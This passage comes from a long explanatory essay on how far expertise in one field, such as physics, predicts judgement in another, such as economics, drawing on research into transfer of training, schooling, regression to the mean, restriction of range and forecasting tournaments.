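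| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Children in a passive control group carry on as usual, while those in an active one do some other new activity, which gives them the same excitement as the trained children and similar reasons to expect to improve. Compared with active groups, children who learned music or practised working memory gained less than one IQ point, and the true effect could well be zero. But working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 of a standard deviation even against active groups, so it did help with tasks similar to those the children had practised.

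Gobet and Sala later combined 14 meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and 21,968 people of all ages. The training included chess, music, working memory, video games and exercise games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before correction. It was 0.00 when they used only comparisons with active control groups and allowed for unpublished studies, and differences between types of training were no larger than chance would produce. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about cognitive training for athletes.

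Some researchers dispute that the type of control group affects the results. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* calls the evidence for far transfer practically non-existent, but also cites a meta-analysis in which active and passive control groups gave the same result. Gobet and Sala object to a similar analysis by Au and colleagues because it counted some studies more than once and mixed near with far transfer. They also think many supposedly active groups weren't active enough. A laboratory in Padua reported medium to large benefits from memory training in older adults, but its control groups often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. When other researchers compared the same training with a demanding visual search task, they found no far transfer.

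A group of 48 researchers in the field has objected that every programme is different, so a pooled average is a poor guide to any one of them. Gobet and Sala reply that this can be tested. If some programmes worked and others didn't, the results should vary more than chance alone would explain, and they don't. The reply is convincing for working memory training, which has dozens of samples, but chess had only three with an active control group, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

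None of these experiments resembles a career in physics. Most of the programmes were short, and the researchers measured success by cognitive tests and schoolwork, not by how well people judged questions such as economic policy. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that just any mental effort improves thinking in general.

### What schooling changes

School lasts far longer than a course of memory training, and it does raise test scores. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob published a meta-analysis of 142 estimates from 42 data sets, with more than 600,000 participants. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* summarises the result as a gain of about one to five IQ points for each additional year of education.

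The benefit to IQ varied with the stage of education and how researchers measured it. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives figures of 5.23 IQ points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. The first two come from natural experiments, in which something other than ability determines who gets more schooling. For example, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with the timing varying more or less at random between areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) describes a study that compared the IQ scores of over 100,000 young men from these areas and estimated the benefit at 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling.

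The figure for higher education is less secure. Researchers compare people who had the same test score before university, but those who went on to university may just have scored below their usual level on that first test, so their later scores might have been higher anyway. The same problem arises with the teenagers who had equal reasoning scores but different vocabularies. This uncertainty matters here because physicists train at university.

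Higher test scores don't necessarily mean higher *g*. Ritchie and colleagues compared three models of how education affects scores, using data from 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, in 1947, and all took a set of ten at about 70. In the first model, education raised only *g*. In the second, it raised *g* and also had separate effects on some of the tests. In the third, it affected individual tests directly and left *g* unchanged. The third model fitted best, but the other two also fitted well, so the study favours the third without ruling them out.

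However, "specific" skills may be quite broad. In the best model, seven of the ten tests benefited, including one of reasoning with abstract patterns. The other three all tested working memory. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, isolated the effect of schooling in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, and found that it improved working memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems as well as knowledge. Their results suggest that school teaches more than its own subjects, but they don't settle whether *g* rises, since many separate improvements could produce much the same results.

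Thorndike and Woodworth's theory is consistent with most of this. Pupils spend years reading instructions, working under time limits and looking for rules in unfamiliar material, and intelligence tests require all of these skills. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge from school may help with reasoning and memory because it gives people better strategies and makes them better at taking tests. Physicists and economists have both had this education, so it gives a physicist no advantage over the economists the journalist could have asked instead.

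### Ability and learning a job

General ability helps people benefit from training, even though training rarely raises it. *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success*, a careers essay, argues that cleverer people do better at work mainly because they learn more quickly what the job requires. In one of its examples, a US Steel plant in Pennsylvania stopped choosing apprentices by their scores on a mental ability test in 1978 and used an easy test and seniority instead. The new apprentices learned less and dropped out more often. This is weak evidence because it compares a single plant before and after the change, and other things may have changed too.

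The larger studies point the same way. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, report that cognitive tests correlate with performance in job training at about 0.50 on average. In one study of soldiers, test scores correlated with knowledge of the job at 0.46. These figures show who knows most after training, which is not quite the same as who learned fastest, because some people start with an advantage. (In the research on children in Nicosia, *g* hardly predicted improvement once the researchers had allowed for age and starting point.)

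Researchers disagree more about how well ability predicts performance in the job itself. For over 20 years, the standard estimate was a correlation of 0.51, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998 after combining decades of research. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31. If the revised figure is right, ability accounts for about 10 per cent of the differences in people's performance, instead of 26 per cent.

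The revision concerns a statistical correction for restriction of range. If an employer hires only the applicants with the highest scores, the people it hires will all have similar scores, which will be of little use in predicting who does the job best, even though the test might have been very good at telling strong applicants from weak ones. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would have been among all the applicants. In a study of 7,093 American military personnel that Hambrick and colleagues describe, the adjustment raised the median correlation between test scores and hands-on performance from 0.26 to 0.38. The usual formula gives that result if the spread of scores in the selected group is about 65 per cent of the spread in the group it came from.

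Schmidt and Hunter had applied a large adjustment of this kind to all the studies. But in most of them, psychologists had tested people who already had the job and whom the employer had chosen in some other way. Sackett and colleagues argued that these employees' scores would vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so these studies needed little or no adjustment.

In-Sue Oh and others replied that the range of scores can be narrow in such studies too. Interviews and qualifications favour people who would do well on the test, and workers who can't do the job tend to leave, so an unadjusted estimate is too low. If an employer hires the better half of applicants by the test itself, the spread of their scores falls by about 40 per cent. If it hires the better half by an interview that correlates with the test at 0.5, the spread falls by only 8 per cent, and hiring just the best tenth by that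 interview reduces it by 11 per cent. Oh and colleagues may be right that some adjustment is due, but only several rounds of selection, or a hiring method that correlates much more strongly with the test, would justify one as large as the old figure needed.

The higher estimates in popular writing deserve more suspicion. The careers essay quotes correlations of 0.56 to 0.84 from Schmidt and Hunter, which would make ability the main explanation of success in many jobs. Sackett and colleagues also found that tests of job knowledge, with a correlation of 0.40, predicted performance better than tests of general ability. An employer who can find out what someone knows about the work therefore has less need to rely on their general ability.

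### Practice and ability

The psychologist Anders Ericsson thought that even modest estimates of the role of ability among experts were too high. In 1993, he and two colleagues argued that the best performers are distinguished by deliberate practice, which is effortful work, with feedback, on tasks designed to correct particular weaknesses. On this view, a quick mind helps beginners, but the advantage fades as they build up the knowledge and habits of the field. Chase and Simon's results fit well with this, since a chess player can recognise a pattern without reasoning it out.

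Some evidence suggests that the advantage of higher cognitive ability fades as people gain expertise. Across 19 studies of chess, the correlation between cognitive ability and skill averaged only 0.22. The correlation between skill and the ability to solve new problems was 0.33 among unranked players and 0.10 among ranked ones. However, nearly all the unranked players were young and nearly all the ranked ones were adults, so age may explain the difference. In a study of 67 people who mapped the rock beneath a landscape, those who were better at visualising shapes made more accurate maps, but only if they knew little geology.

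Hambrick and colleagues think it is unproven that ability matters less as people gain expertise. They found 15 studies that compared people at different levels of expertise. Ability mattered less among the more expert in three of them but not in ten, and the other two were unclear. Many of the studies had so few participants that they could easily have missed a real difference. In one of Hambrick's experiments, with 57 pianists, deliberate practice accounted for 45 per cent of the differences in how well they sight-read music. Working memory accounted for another 7.4 per cent, and it helped those who had practised most about as much as it helped the others.

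The evidence from ordinary jobs is stronger because the samples are much larger. Hambrick and colleagues analysed data on 10,088 American military personnel in 31 jobs. The correlation between test scores and hands-on performance was 0.34 in the first year, 0.21 in the second and 0.22 after more than three years. In a data set of about 16,000 civilian workers, it was still 0.20 among those with more than ten years' experience. This contradicts the simplest version of Ericsson's view, in which enough experience makes ability irrelevant. But few cooks and supply clerks have practised in the way Ericsson meant, so we can't infer much from these results about the best people in a field.

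Both sides can accept that knowledge and practice in a field usually explain more about performance in it than general ability does. Among Go players, for example, general tests correlated at 0.18 on average with skill at choosing moves, while tests of reasoning and memory that used Go positions correlated at 0.46. The difference is smaller among scientists. Scores on the general part of the Graduate Record Examination, which many American universities have used for postgraduate admissions, correlate at 0.15 with how often other researchers later cite the person's work, while scores on the test of the applicant's own subject correlate at 0.20.

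If Ericsson is even partly right, the physicist's fame is weaker evidence of general ability than it looks. Some of the success came from thousands of hours of work on physics alone, and a novice can't tell from the record how much was due to that practice rather than to general ability.

A record in one field therefore shows that someone could probably learn another, not that they already know it. In the military data, personnel with the lowest test scores still performed worse after more than three years than the highest scorers had in their first year. But those high scorers had already trained for the job, so the result doesn't justify trusting a clever but untrained newcomer over an experienced specialist. A physicist who has never studied economics is more like a recruit who scored well on the test but hasn't started training.

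Learning physics might still help people learn economics faster than their general ability would predict. Thorndike and Woodworth pointed out that their experiments couldn't rule this out, because they had measured whether practice made people better at a second task straight away, not whether it helped them improve at that task faster afterwards. Most trials of chess, music and memory training can't rule it out either, because they tested people on other tasks without first letting them learn those tasks. Even if learning physics does have this effect, it would help only physicists who went on to study economics.

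## How much does excellence in one domain predict in another?

A physicist who has never studied economics can rely only on general ability and on whatever physics and economics have in common. The physicist's advantage over other people in economics depends on how exceptional the physicist is and how strongly ability in physics correlates with ability in economics.

### From F to D in numbers

To compare scores in two fields, put them on the same scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. On this scale, 0 is average, 1 is better than about 84 per cent of people, and only about one person in 740 scores above 3. Suppose also that scores follow the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve in which most people are near the average and very few are far from it. Then, for someone who scores *z* in F,

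expected score in D = *r* × *z*, with a spread of √(1 − *r*²).

The spread is the standard deviation of D scores among people who all have the same score in F.

If a physicist scores 3 standard deviations above the adult average in physics, and the correlation between physics and economics scores is 0.5, the physicist's expected score in economics is 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 93 per cent of adults. Actual scores vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.87, so the physicist has about a 28 per cent chance of scoring above 2, compared with 2.3 per cent for a random adult. If the correlation is 0.3, the expected score is 0.9 and the chance of scoring above 2 is about 12 per cent.

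These are large advantages over a random adult. But if trained economists score 2 on average, the physicist will do worse than the typical economist 72 per cent of the time when *r* is 0.5, and 88 per cent of the time when it is 0.3. The physicist's expected score would equal the economists' average only if *r* were 0.67.

Whenever *r* is below 1, the expected score in D is closer to average than the score in F, an effect called regression to the mean. Francis Galton, who introduced the idea, estimated in the 1880s that children's heights are on average about two-thirds as far from the mean as their parents' heights. This happens because someone who scores 3 in physics usually has several advantages at once, such as general ability, a particular talent for physics, good teachers and luck, and only some of them help with economics. Likewise, we should expect the best economists to be less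 exceptional at physics than at economics.

People often forget to allow for this. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, found that people predict whatever outcome best resembles the evidence and take little account of how reliable the evidence is. Participants who predicted students' grades from three kinds of information made about equally extreme predictions from each, although some kinds were much more useful than others. A novice who does the same with the physicist will expect a score of 3 in economics, which is twice what the evidence supports if *r* is 0.5.

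The formula also assumes that the person comes from the population in which researchers measured *r*, which is one reason it may not apply to AI systems.

### Measured correlations

The values 0.5 and 0.3 are only illustrations. *Pleiotropy across academic subjects at the end of compulsory education* gives real correlations between pupils' exam results in different subjects. The table shows what they would imply for a pupil who scores 3 in mathematics.

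| Other subject | Correlation with mathematics | Expected score | Chance of scoring above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 1.95 | 47% |
| Humanities | 0.58 | 1.74 | 37% |
| English | 0.57 | 1.71 | 36% |
| Art | 0.40 | 1.20 | 19% |

Short mental tasks tend to have lower correlations than most of these. Erceg and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.41, which would give an expected score of about 1.2. Their least typical task had a correlation of 0.18, which would give only about 0.5.

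School results probably overstate how well a physicist would judge economics, because pupils have had lessons in both subjects, and hard work and good revision help in every exam. But a single exam is a rough measure of ability, so the correlations between the underlying abilities are higher than the table suggests. For a physicist and economics, a value between 0.3 and 0.5 seems more plausible than 0.65, but this is a guess.

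### Why some fields predict better than others

If *g* is all that two fields have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings on *g*. Two fields with loadings of 0.7 correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so an *r* of about 0.5 requires both to depend quite heavily on *g*.

We can test this rule on school subjects. Deary, Strand and colleagues, in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children from an intelligence test at 11 to national exams at 16. *g* accounted for 58.6 per cent of the differences between pupils in mathematics, 48 per cent in English and 18.1 per cent in art and design. The square roots of these shares give loadings of about 0.77, 0.69 and 0.43. Multiplying the loadings for each pair, mathematics and English should correlate at 0.53, mathematics and art at 0.33, and English and art at 0.29.

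The measured correlations are 0.57, 0.40 and 0.47. All three are higher than *g* alone would predict, especially the one between English and art. The two studies tested different pupils, so the smaller differences from the predictions may mean little, but English and art seem to share something besides *g*, perhaps an interest in culture or a willingness to put effort into coursework. Physics and economics both use mathematical modelling, which might raise the correlation between them in the same way.

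Loadings also vary within a subject. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* reports loadings for 15 tests from Project Talent, a large survey of American high-school students. The loading was 0.85 for reading comprehension and 0.80 for general knowledge of mathematics, but only 0.55 for advanced high-school mathematics. One likely reason is that scores on the advanced test depended on whether students had taken the course. Professional physics and economics are more like the advanced course than like general knowledge. If each has a loading of 0.55, *g* alone produces a correlation of only 0.30 between them.

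### Luck in the record

So far, the physicist's score of 3 has stood for actual skill in physics. A novice sees only a record, which also reflects luck, such as joining the right laboratory at the right time or getting the credit for shared work. A record's reliability is the share of the variation in people's records that comes from differences in skill. It is also the correlation we would expect between people's first and second records if everyone could repeat their career with the same skill but new luck.

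To allow for luck, multiply *r* by the square root of the reliability. If physics records have a reliability of 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 between the skills becomes

0.5 × √0.6 ≈ 0.39

between the physics record and skill in economics. The physicist's expected score in economics falls from 1.5 to about 1.2, and the chance of scoring above 2 falls from 28 to 18 per cent. Even in physics, we should expect a second career to produce a record of only 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

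Long records are more reliable than short ones because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. If one achievement has a reliability of *ρ*, a record of *n* similar achievements has a reliability of *nρ*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), as long as the luck in each is independent. If one discovery has a reliability of 0.2, a physicist known for that discovery alone has an expected score in economics of about 0.7, even if the discovery was exceptional enough to count as a 3. Six such discoveries together have a reliability of 0.6, which gives the expected score of 1.2 above. But luck in science may not be independent, since early success can bring money and colleagues that make later success more likely.

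Averaging over many performances also explains some very high correlations in research on schools. Deary and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between *g* and a general factor of exam performance across subjects. *Intelligence and school grades* (Roth, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 240 samples totalling 105,185 people and found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and grades, even after correcting for measurement error. The higher figure is the correlation between what many tests have in common and what many exams have in common. It leaves out most of what is peculiar to one subject, so it is the wrong figure for a novice asking about economics in particular.

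Records also become less useful as they age. Breit et al. (2024), in *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, combined 205 studies that tested the same people more than once. For people aged 20, scores on the same ability five years apart correlated at 0.76. Test error lowers that figure somewhat, and adults' abilities are more stable than young children's. Even so, a prize for work done 30 years ago is weaker evidence of the physicist's ability now than at the time.

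### When the person also has a record in D

Suppose the physicist has started to make economic forecasts, and the novice can check how they turned out. The novice now has two records to combine. If *f* is the physics record, *d* is the record of forecasts and *ρ* is the reliability of *d*, the best estimate of skill in economics is

[√*ρ* (1 − *r*²) *d* + *r*(1 − *ρ*) *f*] / (1 − *r*²*ρ*).

As *ρ* rises, the weight on the physics record falls, and it would reach zero if the forecasts were perfectly reliable, because the novice would already know how good the physicist was at economics. The table shows how quickly the weight falls when *r* is 0.5, the physics record is free of luck and a single forecast has a reliability of 0.1. The last column gives the estimate for a physicist who scores 3 in physics but whose forecasts are average.

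| Number of forecasts | Reliability of the forecasts | Weight on forecasts | Weight on physics | Estimated skill in economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.9 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.4 |

Three forecasts should count as much as a whole career in physics, even though the result of each is mostly luck. Thirty-six forecasts account for 80 per cent of the differences in skill between people, and adding the physics record raises this only to about 81 per cent. If the physics record has a reliability of 0.6, its weight in the last row falls further, to about 0.09.

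The physics record is therefore most useful when nobody has direct evidence, as is often the case with economic policy. But a novice who can find even a few scored forecasts should look at those before considering the physicist's fame.

### Why the correlation looks weak among physicists

Skill in physics can predict skill in economics across the whole population even if the two are barely correlated among professional physicists. Physicists vary less in their skill at physics than the population does, and this restriction of range weakens the correlation, just as it can make a good hiring test look useless. If the correlation (*r*) is 0.5 in the whole population, it will be about 0.33 among the better half at physics and 0.18 among the top 1 per cent.

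However, selecting people by their skill in physics doesn't change the economics score we should expect for a given physics score. Each extra standard deviation in physics still adds half a standard deviation to the expected score in economics, so we should expect a physicist who scores 3 in physics to score 1.5 in economics. The low correlation does mean that a physics record is a poor way to choose between physicists. If one physicist scores 3.5 in physics and another scores 3, the first has only about a 58 per cent chance of being better at economics.

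Selecting people on both abilities at once can distort the correlation even more. Suppose a think tank hires from the top 10 per cent of people by their combined scores in physics and economics, and *r* is 0.5 in the population. Among those who qualify, the correlation is about −0.33. The hiring rule produces this negative correlation, because anyone who qualified with a modest score in physics must have done very well in economics, and the reverse. A visitor to the think tank might wrongly conclude that a talent for physics makes people worse at economics.

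This may be one reason brilliant people so often seem foolish outside their own fields. The public mostly hears from people who are prominent for something, and people who are outstanding in one way can become prominent without being good in others. If the physicist was selected in this way, the simple formula no longer applies, because it assumes that the novice knows only the physics score.

### The best physicist is rarely the best economist

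*Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains why people at the very top of one measure are seldom at the very top of another. The fastest servers in tennis are very good players, but they aren't the best players of their time. If you plot two correlated abilities, the points form a rough ellipse, and the point furthest to the right is usually not the highest.

In the essay's example, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. People four standard deviations above average in intelligence have a big advantage, but there are so few of them that probably none will also be exceptionally conscientious. Far more people are three standard deviations above average, and some of them will be conscientious enough to end up richer than the cleverest. The richest person is therefore likely to come from this group, even though the cleverest people are richer on average.

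The share of top physicists who are also top economists shrinks as the cutoff for "top" gets stricter. If scores in the two fields have a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, about 32 per cent of the people in the top 10 per cent at physics are also in the top 10 per cent at economics. The overlap is about 13 per cent for the top 1 per cent and about 5 per cent for the top 0.1 per cent. With normally distributed scores, it approaches zero as the cutoff rises, for any correlation below 1. *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* traces the general condition for this result to a 1960 work by Sibuya.

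Those small percentages are still much higher than chance. A random adult has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the top 0.1 per cent at economics, and someone in the top 0.1 per cent at physics has about 54 times that chance. So a search for brilliant economists could sensibly start with brilliant physicists, though most of them would not be brilliant at economics.

If two measures have a correlation of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average on one should be only two above average on the other. *Why the tails come apart* gives this example but mistakenly calls the 0.5 an "R-square". The R-square is 0.25, meaning that one measure accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other. At this correlation, the best physicist in a million, who would score about 4.8 standard deviations above average in physics, would have an expected score of 2.4 above average in economics. About 8,000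 of the million would score higher in economics.

The essay also considers whether too much of a good thing can be harmful, as when a tennis player works on the serve and neglects the rest of the game. According to the essay, such trade-offs are common but aren't needed to explain the general pattern. They could matter for the physicist, though, because someone who became the best in the world at physics probably spent almost all their working time on it and had less time to read about economics than a merely good physicist. If so, the expected score in economics would rise more slowly at the top than the formula predicts, and might fall.

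### Does *g* matter less at high ability?

Spearman suspected that *g* explains less of the difference in ability among very able people, an idea now called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If he was right, correlations from the general population overstate how closely abilities are related in people like the physicist. *How Specific Abilities Might Throw 'g' a Curve* compares *g* to fuel. When fuel is short, every ability suffers, but people with plenty of it can differ more in their particular talents.

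Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from about a century of research and found that correlations between tests, and their loadings on *g*, fall as ability rises. For example, in a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their verbal reasoning, the first component of seven other tests accounted for 43.6 per cent of the variation among the lower scorers and 36.2 per cent among the higher scorers. These figures correspond to average correlations of roughly 0.34 and 0.26.

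Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, describe several reasons to doubt comparisons of test correlations between low and high scorers. The result can depend on where researchers divide the group and on whether the test has too many easy or too many hard questions. Sorjonen and Melin add that some people do badly on every test in a session because they are ill, bored or confused by the language. This raises the correlations among low scorers, even if *g* matters equally at every level.

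Sorjonen and Melin tested this by simulating groups of 10,000 people for whom *g* had the same effect at all levels of ability. When they added disturbances of varying strength, correlations were higher among the low scorers, as Spearman's law predicts. More modern methods, which don't divide people into groups, were less prone to this false positive. But when most people performed close to their true level and a few far below it, the simulated data still met all the modern criteria for the law 81 per cent of the time. Sorjonen and Melin claim only that this could have contributed to some of the positive findings.

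Studies of children also disagree about how strong the effect is. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at 7, 9 and 10. The first component was always more important among the less able, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, used data on 17,979 American children. The effect of *g* weakened at higher levels in 26 of their 34 estimates and strengthened in two, while the other six were inconclusive. Most of the effects were small.

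The best estimate of its size comes from *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, a preprint that combines 29 German samples totalling 42,207 children and adolescents. It estimates that loadings fall by 0.046 for each standard deviation increase in ability, with a margin of error from 0.028 to 0.064. A physicist who scores 3 in a field with a loading of 0.7 has an expected *g* of 2.1. If the loading of economics fell at this rate, the physicist's expected score there would drop from about 1.5 to about 1.3.

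The effect may be larger in adults. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) analysed results from 4,129 people on the German versions of the Wechsler tests, the most widely used intelligence tests, and found weaker loadings at higher ability at all ages, especially in young adults. According to Petrova's *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (2026), the effect rises sharply from the mid-teens to the late twenties and is more moderate in later adulthood. All these samples come from the general population and contain few people as able as a top physicist, so applying the results to one means extrapolating well beyond most of the data. Diminishing returns are probably real, but they probably matter less than luck in the physicist's case.

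In the data from American children, mathematical ability separate from *g* explained almost none of the differences in mathematics scores at the start of school. By the fifth grade it explained about 14 per cent, while *g* still explained about 71 per cent. If five years of primary school can separate mathematics from other abilities by this much, decades of work as a physicist may separate ability in physics much further from ability in economics.

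### The physicist against the economists

The physicist's chance of beating the typical economist depends on how far ahead of the public economists are. Their average score of 2 was only an assumption, so the table shows the chance for other averages. The middle row allows for luck in the physics record.

| Correlation with skill in economics | Economists average 0.5 | Economists average 1 | Economists average 2 | Economists average 3 |
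|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 88% | 72% | 28% | 4% |
| 0.39 | 76% | 57% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.30 | 66% | 46% | 12% | 1% |

The physicist's chances depend much more on how much training in economics helps with the question than on how brilliant the physicist is, so a novice would learn more by finding out how much the training helps.

On technical questions, economists may be much more than 3 standard deviations ahead. Most adults have never learned how to estimate the effect of a tax from data, for example, and could not do it. Scores would then form two separate groups instead of a bell curve, with the untrained physicist in the lower one, and even the last column would overestimate the physicist's performance. Training may help very little in predicting what the stock market will do next year. The physicist might do as well as the typical economist on that question, but mostly because neither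 could predict the answer.

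## Is good judgement itself a general ability?

An intelligence test scores people on questions whose answers the examiner already knows. When a journalist asks the physicist whether a new tariff will cause a recession, nobody knows the answer yet, and economists may disagree. The physicist has to decide which evidence to believe and how confident to be. If some people are better at this whatever the subject, someone who has been right about several open questions should be more likely than others to be right about the next one.

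### A general factor of correctness

The half-serious plan to take investment advice from economists who were right about the Clovis people depends on good judgement being a general ability. The essay that proposed the plan calls this ability the "general factor of correctness", by analogy with *g*. If the factor exists, people who are right about the effects of a higher minimum wage will also be right more often than chance about whether artificial sweeteners are safe.

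The essay builds on an older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, he suggests that people who hold one unpopular view tend to hold others. For example, someone who thinks explosives destroyed the World Trade Center is probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. But some contrarians may disagree with the majority because they have thought carefully, and these contrarians should tend to be right on many subjects.

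Yudkowsky would find these people by asking ten thousand intellectuals about a long list of unpopular views and picking out those who were right on a few questions he considers settled. One of these is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. He accepts this interpretation, and suggests asking a thousand economists about it to see whether those who agree with him also have different expectations about the economy from those who don't. He knew of no survey like this.

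Choosing the settled questions is difficult. Many physicists reject many-worlds, and a pollster who was confident but mistaken about it would select people who shared the mistake, without a novice being able to tell. Yudkowsky admits that a longer list would be more likely to include a wrong answer. He also admits that his few examples have more in common with one another than with a subject such as nutrition, so people who get them all right may just be good at one kind of abstract argument.

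The Clovis essay raises several other problems. Anyone who follows expert consensus on everything will usually be right, but a novice can do that without the physicist's help, so the essay proposes scoring people only where they disagree with the experts. A survey might also just measure intelligence or education. Or the correlation could come entirely from people at the bottom of the scale. Someone with severe delusions is wrong about many unrelated things, which would make correctness look general even if it were not among everyone else.

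Finally, the factor might only be calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person calls events 80 per cent likely, about 80 per cent of them happen. This is a skill, but people can have it without knowing much. If half the events on a list happen, someone who says "50 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which events will happen.

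### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of choosing settled questions, because participants give probabilities for future events whose outcomes later become known. In 2011, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, launched a tournament between five university research groups. The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's participants made about 199 events over two years.

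The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. If you give an event a 75 per cent chance and it happens, your score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

If it doesn't happen, your score is 1.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. The participants averaged 0.30, whereas spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers to each question would have scored 0.53.

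Beating 0.53 may not take much judgement. Suppose the answer to one yes-or-no question in five is "yes", because most things stay as they are from month to month. Someone who always said "20 per cent" would score 0.32 on average.

The consistency of individual forecasters is better evidence of skill. After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best forecasters and the 100 worst. The best group remained more accurate on the remaining questions, by an average of about half a standard deviation, and the gap lasted until the end of the tournament. The reliability of people's scores over all their questions was 0.88. It would be much lower if accuracy were mostly luck.

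That figure is high because the participants attempted 121 questions each on average. By the formula for the reliability of long records, the reliability of a single question is only about 0.06. A novice would need someone's forecasts on about 17 questions before skill explained half the differences between people's records. (The earlier example of a physicist who makes economic forecasts assumed a reliability of 0.1 for each, which now looks optimistic.)

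The Clovis plan judges an economist by one question. Suppose being right about one evenly split dispute correlates at 0.06 with being right about another. An economist who was right about the Clovis people then has a 53 per cent chance of being right about the next dispute. For an economist who was right about nine disputes out of ten, a standard statistical model puts the chance at about 66 per cent. A general factor of correctness could therefore exist and still be of little use to a novice who knows only one or two things that someone got right.

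### What good forecasters have in common

The table shows how accuracy correlated with the characteristics and circumstances that Mellers and colleagues measured.

| | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
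| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

(The article's text also gives a correlation of 0.59 between political knowledge and accuracy, but according to its own table this is the correlation between two tests of political knowledge.)

Intelligence explains only about 5 per cent of the differences in accuracy here, so the tournament did not simply measure intelligence. But the participants were unusually able. They needed a degree to enter, and they scored almost as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a short test of whether people check their first intuitions. Because the participants varied less in ability than the general population does, the correlation between intelligence and accuracy was probably lower than it would be in that population. Intelligence also seemed to matter less as people gained experience, as Ericsson's view of practice would predict. Scores on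 a test of abstract patterns correlated with accuracy at 0.22 over the first 50 questions and 0.10 over the last 50.

In the study by Mellers and colleagues, the participants who revised their forecasts most often were the most accurate. Events usually become easier to predict as they approach, so people who return to a question can use newer information. When the researchers looked only at first forecasts, the advantage of frequent revision disappeared. Some of what looks like good judgement is therefore persistence, which would not help a physicist who answers a journalist's question only once.

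IARPA ran another tournament in 2018 and 2019, with volunteers in the first season and paid online workers in the second. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, compared testing people beforehand with waiting for their results as ways of finding good forecasters. Intelligence, thinking style, knowledge and background together explained 14 per cent of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in the first season and 11 per cent in the second. A model that also included people's results on the first 80 questions of the first season explained 57 per cent of the differences on later questions. In the second season, a model that included results on 200 questions explained 53 per cent.

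Forecasters' results became more useful than the tests after only 20 questions. In the first season, though, the number of forecasts someone had made was the most informative part of a short record, and their accuracy became more important only after 40 questions, so even in a field with clear outcomes, it takes a while to tell skill from effort and luck.

Himmelstein and colleagues also measured calibration, by asking people how confident they were in their answers to a quiz on world affairs. Among the volunteers, 39 per cent were overconfident and 20 per cent underconfident. Education, intelligence and thinking style accounted for most of the variation in forecasting accuracy that the measures taken beforehand could predict, and calibration on the quiz added little. Forecasting skill is therefore unlikely to consist only of good calibration, although the quiz was short and not very reliable.

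People can also show good judgement by being coherent, that is, by giving probabilities that are consistent with one another. If you think a president has a 30 per cent chance of resigning this year, you can't consistently give a 40 per cent chance of a resignation by June. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, but Himmelstein and colleagues report that in earlier research skilled forecasters tended to be both coherent and well calibrated. This is some evidence that people who are good at one part of judgement tend to be good at others.

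### A one-hour test

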